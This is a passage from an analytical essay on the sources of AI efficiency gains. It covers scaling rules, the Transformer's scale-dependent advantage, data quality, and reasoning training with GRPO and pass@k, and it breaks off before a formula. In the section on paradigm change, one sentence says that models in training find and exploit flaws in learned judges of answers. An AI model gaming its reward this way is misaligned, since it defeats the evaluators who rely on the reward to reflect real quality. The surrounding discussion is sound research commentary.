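At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute level used for 2023, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens of training text. The parameter term of the loss is only 0.09, but the data term is 0.43, so most of the reducible loss comes from too little training data. Chinchilla's rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, with terms of 0.19 and 0.24. The total falls from 0.53 to 0.43 for the same compute. A developer following Chinchilla's rule could have matched the loss from Kaplan's rule with 3.7 times less compute.

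The same formula gives a gain of about 7x at 10^23 FLOP but only about 1.2x at 10^20, which may be why nobody corrected the mistake sooner. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

### How two changes make up 88 percent

By extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the study estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360x over the LSTM. Credit for this gain is again divided on a logarithmic scale.

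| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 0.57 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | about 2.6x | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two logarithms add up to 3.12, which is 88% of the 3.53 total. That total corresponds to 2.1x per year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8x in Ho and colleagues' estimate. It leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could include better data, better tokenizers, many untested small improvements, and an error in the LSTM's slope.

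### The same history against two baselines

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method the analyst uses for comparison. Suppose a company adopts a Transformer with mixture of experts, never changes its methods again, and trains a model each year with about four times the compute of the last. An analyst who estimates how much compute an LSTM would have needed to match each model finds that the company's efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year, becoming nearly 19 times as large after six years. A second analyst compares the same models with an ordinary Transformer and finds that the advantage stays at 2x.

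Both calculations are correct, but the first analyst has recorded exponential "algorithmic progress" at a company that invented nothing after the first year. Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he calls the rapid published trend mostly an artifact of this kind of measurement.

The gain depended on both a rare invention and growing compute. Without the Transformer, the added compute would have gone into LSTMs and improved performance much less. But at the scale of the small experiments, the Transformer improved efficiency only about 8x, and that figure reached the hundreds only after years of growth in compute. The previous section's split, with 58% for compute and 42% for algorithms, treats the two as separate factors, but part of the gain it credits to algorithms would have disappeared if compute had stopped growing.

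*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates how large the efficiency gain would have been without growth in compute. It uses figures from the earlier version of the MIT paper, which gave a 21,400x gain from 2017 to 2025. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout, the gain would have been 155x, nearly all of it from the Transformer.

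People have drawn opposite forecasts from this. In the comments on MIT FutureTech's own summary of the first version, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one person concluded that software alone could not bring explosive progress. Another replied that if two changes of slope produced 91% of the gain (the figure at the time), "who knows what is going to happen after third". The study can't show which forecast is right, because two events, one of them the correction of a mistake, are too few to estimate how often such changes occur.

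### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest training runs in the study used roughly 10^17 FLOP, and the headline figures are extrapolated to 10^22. The curves fit the experiments closely, but over five orders of magnitude a small error in slope produces a very large error in the estimate. When the group held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two large changes still accounted for most of it, so the claim that progress was concentrated is much safer than the figure of 3,360x.

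Epoch AI's Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic, and adds that scale-dependence might depend on the scale at which researchers look. At larger scales, the LSTM's curve could bend in either direction. Researchers have not spent years learning how to scale LSTMs, as they have with Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until they found settings that nearly closed the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, so they could not show any advantage Transformers have on long documents.

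The 2x for mixture of experts may also be too low. Forethought cites two scaling papers in which its advantage grows with compute, one estimating 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, but if either is roughly right, mixture of experts is a third scale-dependent change, which the study counted as fixed.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had already proposed the distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only in large models. Using published results, they estimate an efficiency gain of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, both of which they class as compute-dependent. They estimate about 1.7 times each for layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, which they consider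 compute-independent. These figures are rough because the models compared often differ in other ways too.

Sanderson and colleagues ran the tests on a scaled-down GPT-2 that Epoch AI's newsletter described in 2025. Their revised paper reports results for two model sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention and sparse attention, two cheaper forms of the attention step, made the smaller model less efficient (0.67x and 0.52x) and were close to neutral in the larger one (0.93x and 0.96x). The researchers see this as the pattern expected of compute-dependent advances.

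It is weak support, because neither method showed an actual gain and two sizes that differ by a factor of about two can't establish a trend. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster implementation of attention were supposed to be independent of scale, but together they were worth 3.5x in the smaller model and only 1.8x in the larger. The results for sparse attention are also inconsistent. In the larger model it finished with a lower loss than the baseline, 3.42 against 3.54, which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition. The case for scale-dependence rests mainly on the MIT curves.

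### Whether better data did most of the work

Every model in the MIT experiments was trained and tested on the same web text, so the experiments could not measure gains from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the recent progress came from data. Millidge compares two open models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen3 from 2025. Their architectures and training setups are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which are close to what the benchmarks test.

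Millidge compares the two to a child who has wandered in from the jungle and one whose parents have drilled it for the exam since birth. He also cites spending on human-labelled data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI laboratories. He admits that he gives no detailed evidence and that his case is "theoretically just vibes", but he proposes training models with an old and a new recipe on old and new data, with compute fixed, to see which change matters more.

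Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran something close to that test. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset from successive years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models from scratch on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 12.0x as much compute, and moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model, was equivalent to using 3.7x as much.

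This is better evidence than Millidge had, and it supports his view, but it comes from small models. Small models have little capacity, so they gain a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas large models can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Patel and Han say that better filtering may matter less at the frontier. Some of the model improvements were also designed to keep very large training runs stable, and small runs don't need that help. Both effects would make data look more important at 10^19 FLOP than at the frontier. The experiment also leaves out synthetic data and expert-written examples, which are central to Millidge's argument.

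Their two gains also overlap. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44x, but they measured a combined improvement of 1.57x per year, or about 15x over six years. That yearly rate is half of Ho and colleagues' estimate.

The data explanation and the MIT result conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods and use different measures. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the introduction of the Transformer, the largest item in the MIT table. They also measure benchmark scores, which improve when the training data resembles the questions, while the MIT study measures loss. The Transformer and its scaling are therefore the first candidate for explaining why a 2023 model predicts text better than a 2012 model, while data is the better candidate for explaining gains in benchmark scores since 2019.

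A model from Andrej Karpathy's small open project nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and cost $73 to train, while OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes tried to break this 600-fold saving down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering for a particular setup and 8x from data. He chose the factors so that they would multiply to 600, but the breakdown is still a useful check that a large saving doesn't require any one large invention.

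Epoch AI's Ho thinks data and scale-dependence both matter, but he isn't sure that either fits the numbers. In his February 2026 newsletter, he wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependence can, because scale-dependence requires compute to grow for an old invention to yield further gains.

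### What frontier developers have beyond compute

If data and unpublished techniques matter so much, some companies should get more out of their compute than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Neil Thompson also worked on the study of LSTMs and Transformers, so the two aren't fully independent. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and fitted

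ln(y / (1 − y)) = β · log10(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

where y is the score, adjusted for guessing. The period effect stands for progress that all developers share, and the company effect for anything that makes one developer consistently more efficient, such as better data or fine-tuning. With β at 0.79, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side.

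Shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5. Company effects ranged from 2.3x for DeepSeek to about 60x for Microsoft, relative to small developers. Companies therefore had their own efficiency advantages, but the largest belonged to Microsoft, which specialised in small, efficient models and didn't lead the field. Models from the same company also varied greatly. After accounting for company and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

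Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%. That is an improvement of 2.5 in the units of the formula. Scale added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company effects 0.3, while the change in the remainder subtracted 1.3.

The −1.3 comes from both models. Llama 2 70B did about 0.9 better than the formula predicts for its compute, date and developer, and GPT-4.5 did about 0.5 worse. One possible reason for GPT-4.5's shortfall is that its compute figure, an outside website's estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is too high. If the true figure were a tenth of that, scale's contribution would fall to 2.1 and the remainder would shrink to −0.5. Scale would still be the largest item, and it also stayed the largest when Mertens and colleagues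 dropped all models with estimates from that source. But the exact percentages aren't reliable. The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, and frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale when they were included.

Below the frontier, by contrast, shared progress and company effects contributed about equally to a 50-fold drop in the compute major developers needed to score 15%. This supports the earlier suspicion that studies of catch-up overstate how fast methods improve at the frontier.

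The MIT group's two studies seem to disagree, with one crediting an algorithm and the other compute, because they again use different baselines. By late 2022 practically every leading language model was a Transformer, so the second study's β already includes the Transformer's steep slope. That formula therefore counts whatever the Transformer gains from a larger budget as a gain from compute.

### How companies measure their own progress

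This matters for the software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve the software while the stock of chips stays about the same. If past software gains needed growing compute, they are a poor guide to what such systems could achieve without it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small, because companies probably compare new methods with those from a few months or a year earlier rather than with LSTMs.

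He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3x. Part of that gain comes from using more compute. To remove that part, the company could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x. The bias is modest because the comparison includes only one year's growth in compute.

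The MIT exponents allow a rough check. If a year's new methods were as scale-dependent as the Transformer was relative to the LSTM, tripling compute would inflate the measured gain by a factor of 3^0.39, or about 1.5. The company's 3x gain would then be closer to 2x. This correction is larger than the one in Davidson's example but far smaller than the hundredfold distortion that a fixed, old baseline can produce.

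Davidson's argument is about measuring methods already discovered. Discovering them may also require compute, because a method that helps only at scale can look useless in a small trial. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could delay such discoveries as well as reduce their benefits. Davidson asks AI companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale. That would replace his invented numbers with real ones, but it wouldn't show how many of those methods the companies could have discovered on a fixed budget.

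## Estimating what reasoning training added

The estimates so far mostly concern pretraining, but reasoning models gain their advantage afterwards. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and published little about how it was trained. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature*, describes the training in enough detail to follow step by step.

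### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying only RL to V3-Base, its pretrained model before any fine-tuning. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, picking tokens partly at random so that the answers differed. A program then checked them by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right tags, but no reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

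The training procedure then computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward relative to the other answers to the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the reward for tags. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

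Finally, the procedure adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. DeepSeek's name for the method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and the quantity it maximises is

J = average over the group of min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · KL

Here ρ_i is the probability the updated model gives to answer i, divided by the answer's probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once a good answer has become much more probable, raising its probability further brings no benefit. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek used a small β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could eventually drift a long way.

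The cycle then repeats with the updated model answering more questions. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, which took 512 Nvidia H800 chips a little over eight days.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced GRPO a year earlier as a more efficient version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and there it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on two mathematics tests by only about five points each. PPO also trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to serve as a value function of the kind Sutskever expects to be useful. Guo and colleagues left it out because it takes a lot of memory and compute, and because a partial answer is hard to judge when the model may later revise it. In their comparison, though, carefully tuned PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO. GRPO by itself looks like an optimisation, so any change of paradigm has to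 lie in what DeepSeek used it for.

On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, though nobody had asked for this. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as the model rechecked its work more often.

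Guo and colleagues describe a sudden increase in the use of "wait" as an "aha moment". The word was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point. Some of the apparent discovery may therefore have been the model using the extra length.

### What the rest of the R1 recipe added

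R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution, and was poor at following instructions. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and alternated fine-tuning with RL. It first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied RL as before, with a small extra reward for staying in one language. The second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, and the second round of RL added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives scores after each stage, all in percent except for Codeforces, which is a rating from a programming contest site.

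| Test | R1-Zero | First fine-tuning | First RL | Second fine-tuning | Second RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

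The full recipe raised R1-Zero's AIME score by only two points and lowered its score on science questions by four. Its large gains were in programming, following instructions and writing answers that the graders preferred. RL on checkable answers had already produced nearly all the mathematical ability.

DeepSeek started the second fine-tuning from V3-Base again, so the resulting model had no RL of its own when it scored 78.1% on AIME. About 600,000 of the training examples covered reasoning, and most of these were solutions that the RL-trained model had written and that had passed a check. Once RL had produced good solutions, ordinary supervised training on them was enough to pass the ability on to the base model.

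All this took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the chip-hours DeepSeek used for V3's final training run, though the figure leaves out trials on smaller models. The gain per chip-hour depends on the starting point. V3-Base began the RL run at 15.6% on AIME, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%. The chat model isn't a clean baseline either, because part of its fine-tuning data came from an earlier reasoning model.

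### Converting the gain into pretraining compute

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much extra pretraining would have raised benchmark scores as much as reasoning training did. It took a family of models with known compute, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) of benchmark score against pretraining compute. It then used the curve to find the compute needed to match a reasoning model's score. Dividing this by the compute of the ordinary model that the company had probably started from gives the compute-equivalent gain.

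For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in science, the answer was about 9x. The calculation is easy to follow with compute measured in multiples of GPT-4o's:

score = σ(a + b · log10 C)

DeepSeek's paper lists scores of 49.9% for GPT-4o and 75.7% for o1. For GPT-4o, C = 1 and its logarithm is zero, so a must be about 0 to give a score of 50%. Suppose b is 1.2, chosen here to reproduce Epoch AI's result. A tenfold larger pretraining run would then raise the score from 50% to about 77%. A score of 75.7% requires the expression in brackets to equal 1.14, so log10 C = 1.14/1.2 = 0.95, and C is about 9. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less than 20% more training compute for o1 than for GPT-4o.

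The estimated gain depends heavily on the slope, b. The same two scores would give a gain of 27x if b were 0.8, but only 5x if b were 1.6. Errors in the scores have a smaller effect. If o1's true score were three points lower, the gain would fall from 9x to just under 7x.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise on two sets of math problems and with other OpenAI models. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates for the Claude models ranged from 1x to 100x, centered on about 10x, and those for OpenAI's models were broadly similar.

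Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so the gain can be roughly divided in two. The improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking estimates the effect of the training, and the further improvement with extended thinking estimates the effect of the longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so if the total gain was 10x, each contributed a factor of about 3.2.

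### Reasons to distrust the tenfold figure

The pairs of models are guesses. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which model it started from, and o3 may come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. In that case, some of the apparent gain from reasoning came from a better starting model. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgrade of 3.5, so it may also contain improvements unrelated to reasoning.

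There is also an error in the other direction, which makes the estimated gain too low. As with other fits across several generations of models, the effect attributed to compute includes some of the gains from better software, so the curve reaches o1's score at too little compute. Nobody knows which error is larger.

Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, so part of the apparent gain from better training comes from longer output. Extended thinking increases the output by a further factor of 10 to 20. The estimate doesn't account for the compute used by any of this extra inference.

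The choice of benchmarks probably matters most for anyone forecasting general ability. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on the tests for which it had results from both, and found essentially no gain on about 10% of them. On most of the others, the reasoning models did better by more than five percentage points. The tests with little or no gain include guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. Reasoning can also help where answers are hard to check, since reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a very large ordinary model, on AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers. But most benchmarks consist of closed questions with definite answers, which are easy both to grade and to train on, so the share of tasks where reasoning adds essentially nothing is probably higher than 10% in the work people actually do.

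Epoch AI suggests that the gain from reasoning training was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these tests. The comparison is flawed because the MIT group measured the Transformer's advantage by loss, which reasoning training doesn't aim to lower. The evidence supports a gain of at most about 10x for the first reasoning models on questions with checkable answers.

### Whether the ability was already there

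GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives, so RL may have taught R1-Zero nothing new and only made it more likely to do what V3-Base could already do occasionally. Guo and colleagues partly agree. They write that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that V3-Base had seen a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

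Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. If RL creates new ability, the trained model should still be ahead when both models get hundreds of attempts. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up.

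Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were clearly better when given one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually passed them. With 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about nine points. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved.

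They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on these and on 821 others (all scores in percent).

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
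| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy on new problems and hardly affected pass@256. After that, accuracy rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while coverage of new problems fell by more than 4 points. This looks like overfitting to a small set of problems, which is a narrower criticism than saying RL can't extend what a model can do.

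The paper's comparison of six RL algorithms supports the same conclusion. On the new problems, three of the six ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 and three below it. On MATH500, an easier set, all six ended slightly above it. It is safer to conclude from these figures that a short RL run leaves coverage about the same. The choice of algorithm also made little difference to pass@1 on the new problems, which ranged only from 23.8% to 28.1%.

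With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can supply reasoning patterns that a small model would not find on its own. They don't claim that RL can never produce such patterns, and they suggest improving it through better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment.

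### The replies

One objection is that a model given a thousand attempts at an AIME problem may reach the right answer by luck, despite bad reasoning, because the answers are whole numbers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by RL stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The effect was less apparent on two easier sets, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

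They also give a proof of why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. With σ now standing for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages under GRPO are

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

faulty reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

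As long as α is greater than β, GRPO makes correct reasoning more frequent on average. But the proof doesn't show that RL creates reasoning the base model lacks. If p is zero, the model never produces a correct chain to reinforce.

The experiment also has a weakness. The reasoning was judged by an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a version of R1, which may favour solutions that resemble its own. Yue and colleagues had checked some solutions by hand. In one set of school mathematics, they found valid reasoning from the base model for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. For AIME they found it in five of six clear cases, too few to settle the matter for the test where Wen and colleagues saw the largest effect.

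Another objection, made in *ProRL* (2025) by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, is that most RL experiments trained on a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but acknowledged some loss of pass@k. Nvidia's separate report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes about 16,000 chip-hours of RL on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, using about 136,000 problems from five areas. Accuracy rose by about 14 points in mathematics and programming and by 55 points on logic puzzles. These figures are averages over single attempts, so they show that accuracy keeps improving with long training, but not that the base model could never have solved the puzzles.

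Research in 2026 has paid more attention to combining skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes a model better at small steps it can already do, which lets it complete chains of steps that it couldn't before. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its reliability on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would have needed an impractical number of attempts to produce the complete solution.

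*Composition-RL* (2026) reports gains of this kind. Each of its training problems joins two ordinary problems, and solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, longer than any in training, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 74%, compared with 46% after RL on the ordinary problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. As with the logic puzzles, these scores are average accuracy, which can't by itself distinguish new ability from greater reliability.

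*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines pass@256 more directly. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for RL on checkable answers.) The researchers followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. The model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the total fell and hid the gain. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. The result of a second experiment is harder to attribute to chance. When updates came only from problems that the base model had failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

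Clear numbers have not settled the disagreement. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Accuracy at the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage with 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high coverage as proof that the knowledge was already there. They also cite tests in which the model's internal states distinguished faulty from sound reasoning no better after training than before. But by the standard Yue and colleagues set, the rise in coverage counts against Bangera and Gupta's view, because the share of problems the model never solved fell from 5.5% to 3.1%.

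A February 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the question "fundamental and unresolved". It is easier to answer once "new ability" is defined. RL seems mainly to strengthen steps the model learned in pretraining, and with suitable problems it can combine them into solutions that sampling from the base model would almost never find. There is much less evidence that RL teaches steps the base model lacks altogether. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work by Foster and colleagues showing that in many cases RL succeeds only if the base model already has a reasonable chance of producing the desired answers.

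For forecasting, this makes pretraining and RL complements, because a better base model can solve more problems at least occasionally, which gives RL more correct answers to reinforce. The experiments are weaker evidence of how far this can go at the leading companies, because most public studies use models of up to 32 billion parameters and modest RL budgets. Pass@256 also overstates a base model's practical value, because someone has to pay for 256 attempts and then identify the right one. That is feasible for code with good tests but not for most questions people ask.

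### Which kind of paradigm change it was

R1 kept V3's architecture, which rules out one of the three senses of "paradigm". The training signal did change. Earlier RL in post-training had usually relied on a learned model of human preferences to judge answers, but a model in training tends to find and exploit the flaws in such a judge. For reasoning, DeepSeek checked answers automatically instead, which allowed it to run RL for thousands of training steps rather than hundreds. The change would be deeper if RL turned out to teach reasoning steps that were missing from pretraining.

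Reasoning models most clearly meet the third sense, a new place to use compute. R1-Zero's accuracy rose over thousands of steps of RL, and it jumped when DeepSeek let the model write answers twice as long. More RL training and longer answers both turn extra compute into better answers, whether the ability was new or already in the base model.

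## Checking how much of the reasoning gain was bought with more compute

The first gain from reasoning training took little compute. But OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 announcement of o1, also reported that the model kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Companies then increased both, so the progress of reasoning models since then combines the effects of a new method and more compute.

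A developer gains from adopting a method only once, but can keep gaining from scaling it as long as someone can afford the next increase in compute. The two gains are easy to confuse in the first year or so, because the new stage uses so little compute that even a hundredfold increase barely raises the total cost.

### The growth of RL compute from o1 to Grok 4

OpenAI (2025) wrote at o3's release in April 2025 that it had increased both training compute and reasoning at the time of use by another order of magnitude. It also reported that o3 beat o1 at equal cost and speed, so longer answers don't explain the whole improvement. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that the tenfold increase in training compute almost certainly refers to RL alone. OpenAI's launch chart shows an early version of o1 scoring around 25% on AIME with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which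 a model could hardly have done if that were its total training compute.

OpenAI gave no absolute figures, and outsiders' guesses vary widely. Epoch AI reported an estimate that DeepSeek used 6 × 10^23 FLOP on RL for R1, about 20% of its pretraining compute, and generated 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's own figures suggest much less. R1-Zero, which took most of the chip-hours, wrote about 5.3 million answers, which would total under 350 billion tokens even at the maximum length. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Epoch AI puts RL at about 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the pretraining compute. But that model had first trained on R1's solutions, so its RL total is weak evidence of how much compute it takes to reach the frontier.

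xAI made the next large increase. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute it had used before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported the comparison as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. According to R&D World, xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba said it was also ten times that of any rival model. xAI had extended its checkable training problems from mostly mathematics and code to many more subjects, and it credited better infrastructure and algorithms with a sixfold gain in compute efficiency. If that gain came on top of a tenfold increase in compute, effective RL compute grew 60-fold, and methods supplied about 44% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. So even the best-known case of scaling up RL was partly a case of better methods.

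Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this pace could not last. RL compute was growing tenfold every few months, while total compute per training run grew about fourfold per year. Once RL makes up a large part of a run's compute, it can't grow much faster than the total. Epoch AI expected RL to reach that point within about a year. The table shows why, assuming that pretraining compute stays fixed.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Whole run (pretraining = 1) | Growth of the whole run needed for ten times the RL | Time needed if runs grow 4x per year |
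|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09x | under 1 month |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8x | 5 months |
| 100% | 2 | 5.5x | 15 months |
| 1,000% | 11 | 9.2x | 19 months |

These numbers show the burst that Amodei described. Besides being limited by compute, developers may run short of suitable problems, and the experiments that show which problems work may cost more than the final run. But Epoch AI also allowed that progress in reasoning could continue after compute growth slowed, if better data and algorithms had driven most of it.

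### What more RL compute buys

Until late 2025 there was no public counterpart to the scaling laws of pretraining for RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, supplied one from experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and measured how often it solved 1,000 similar problems kept out of the training set. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

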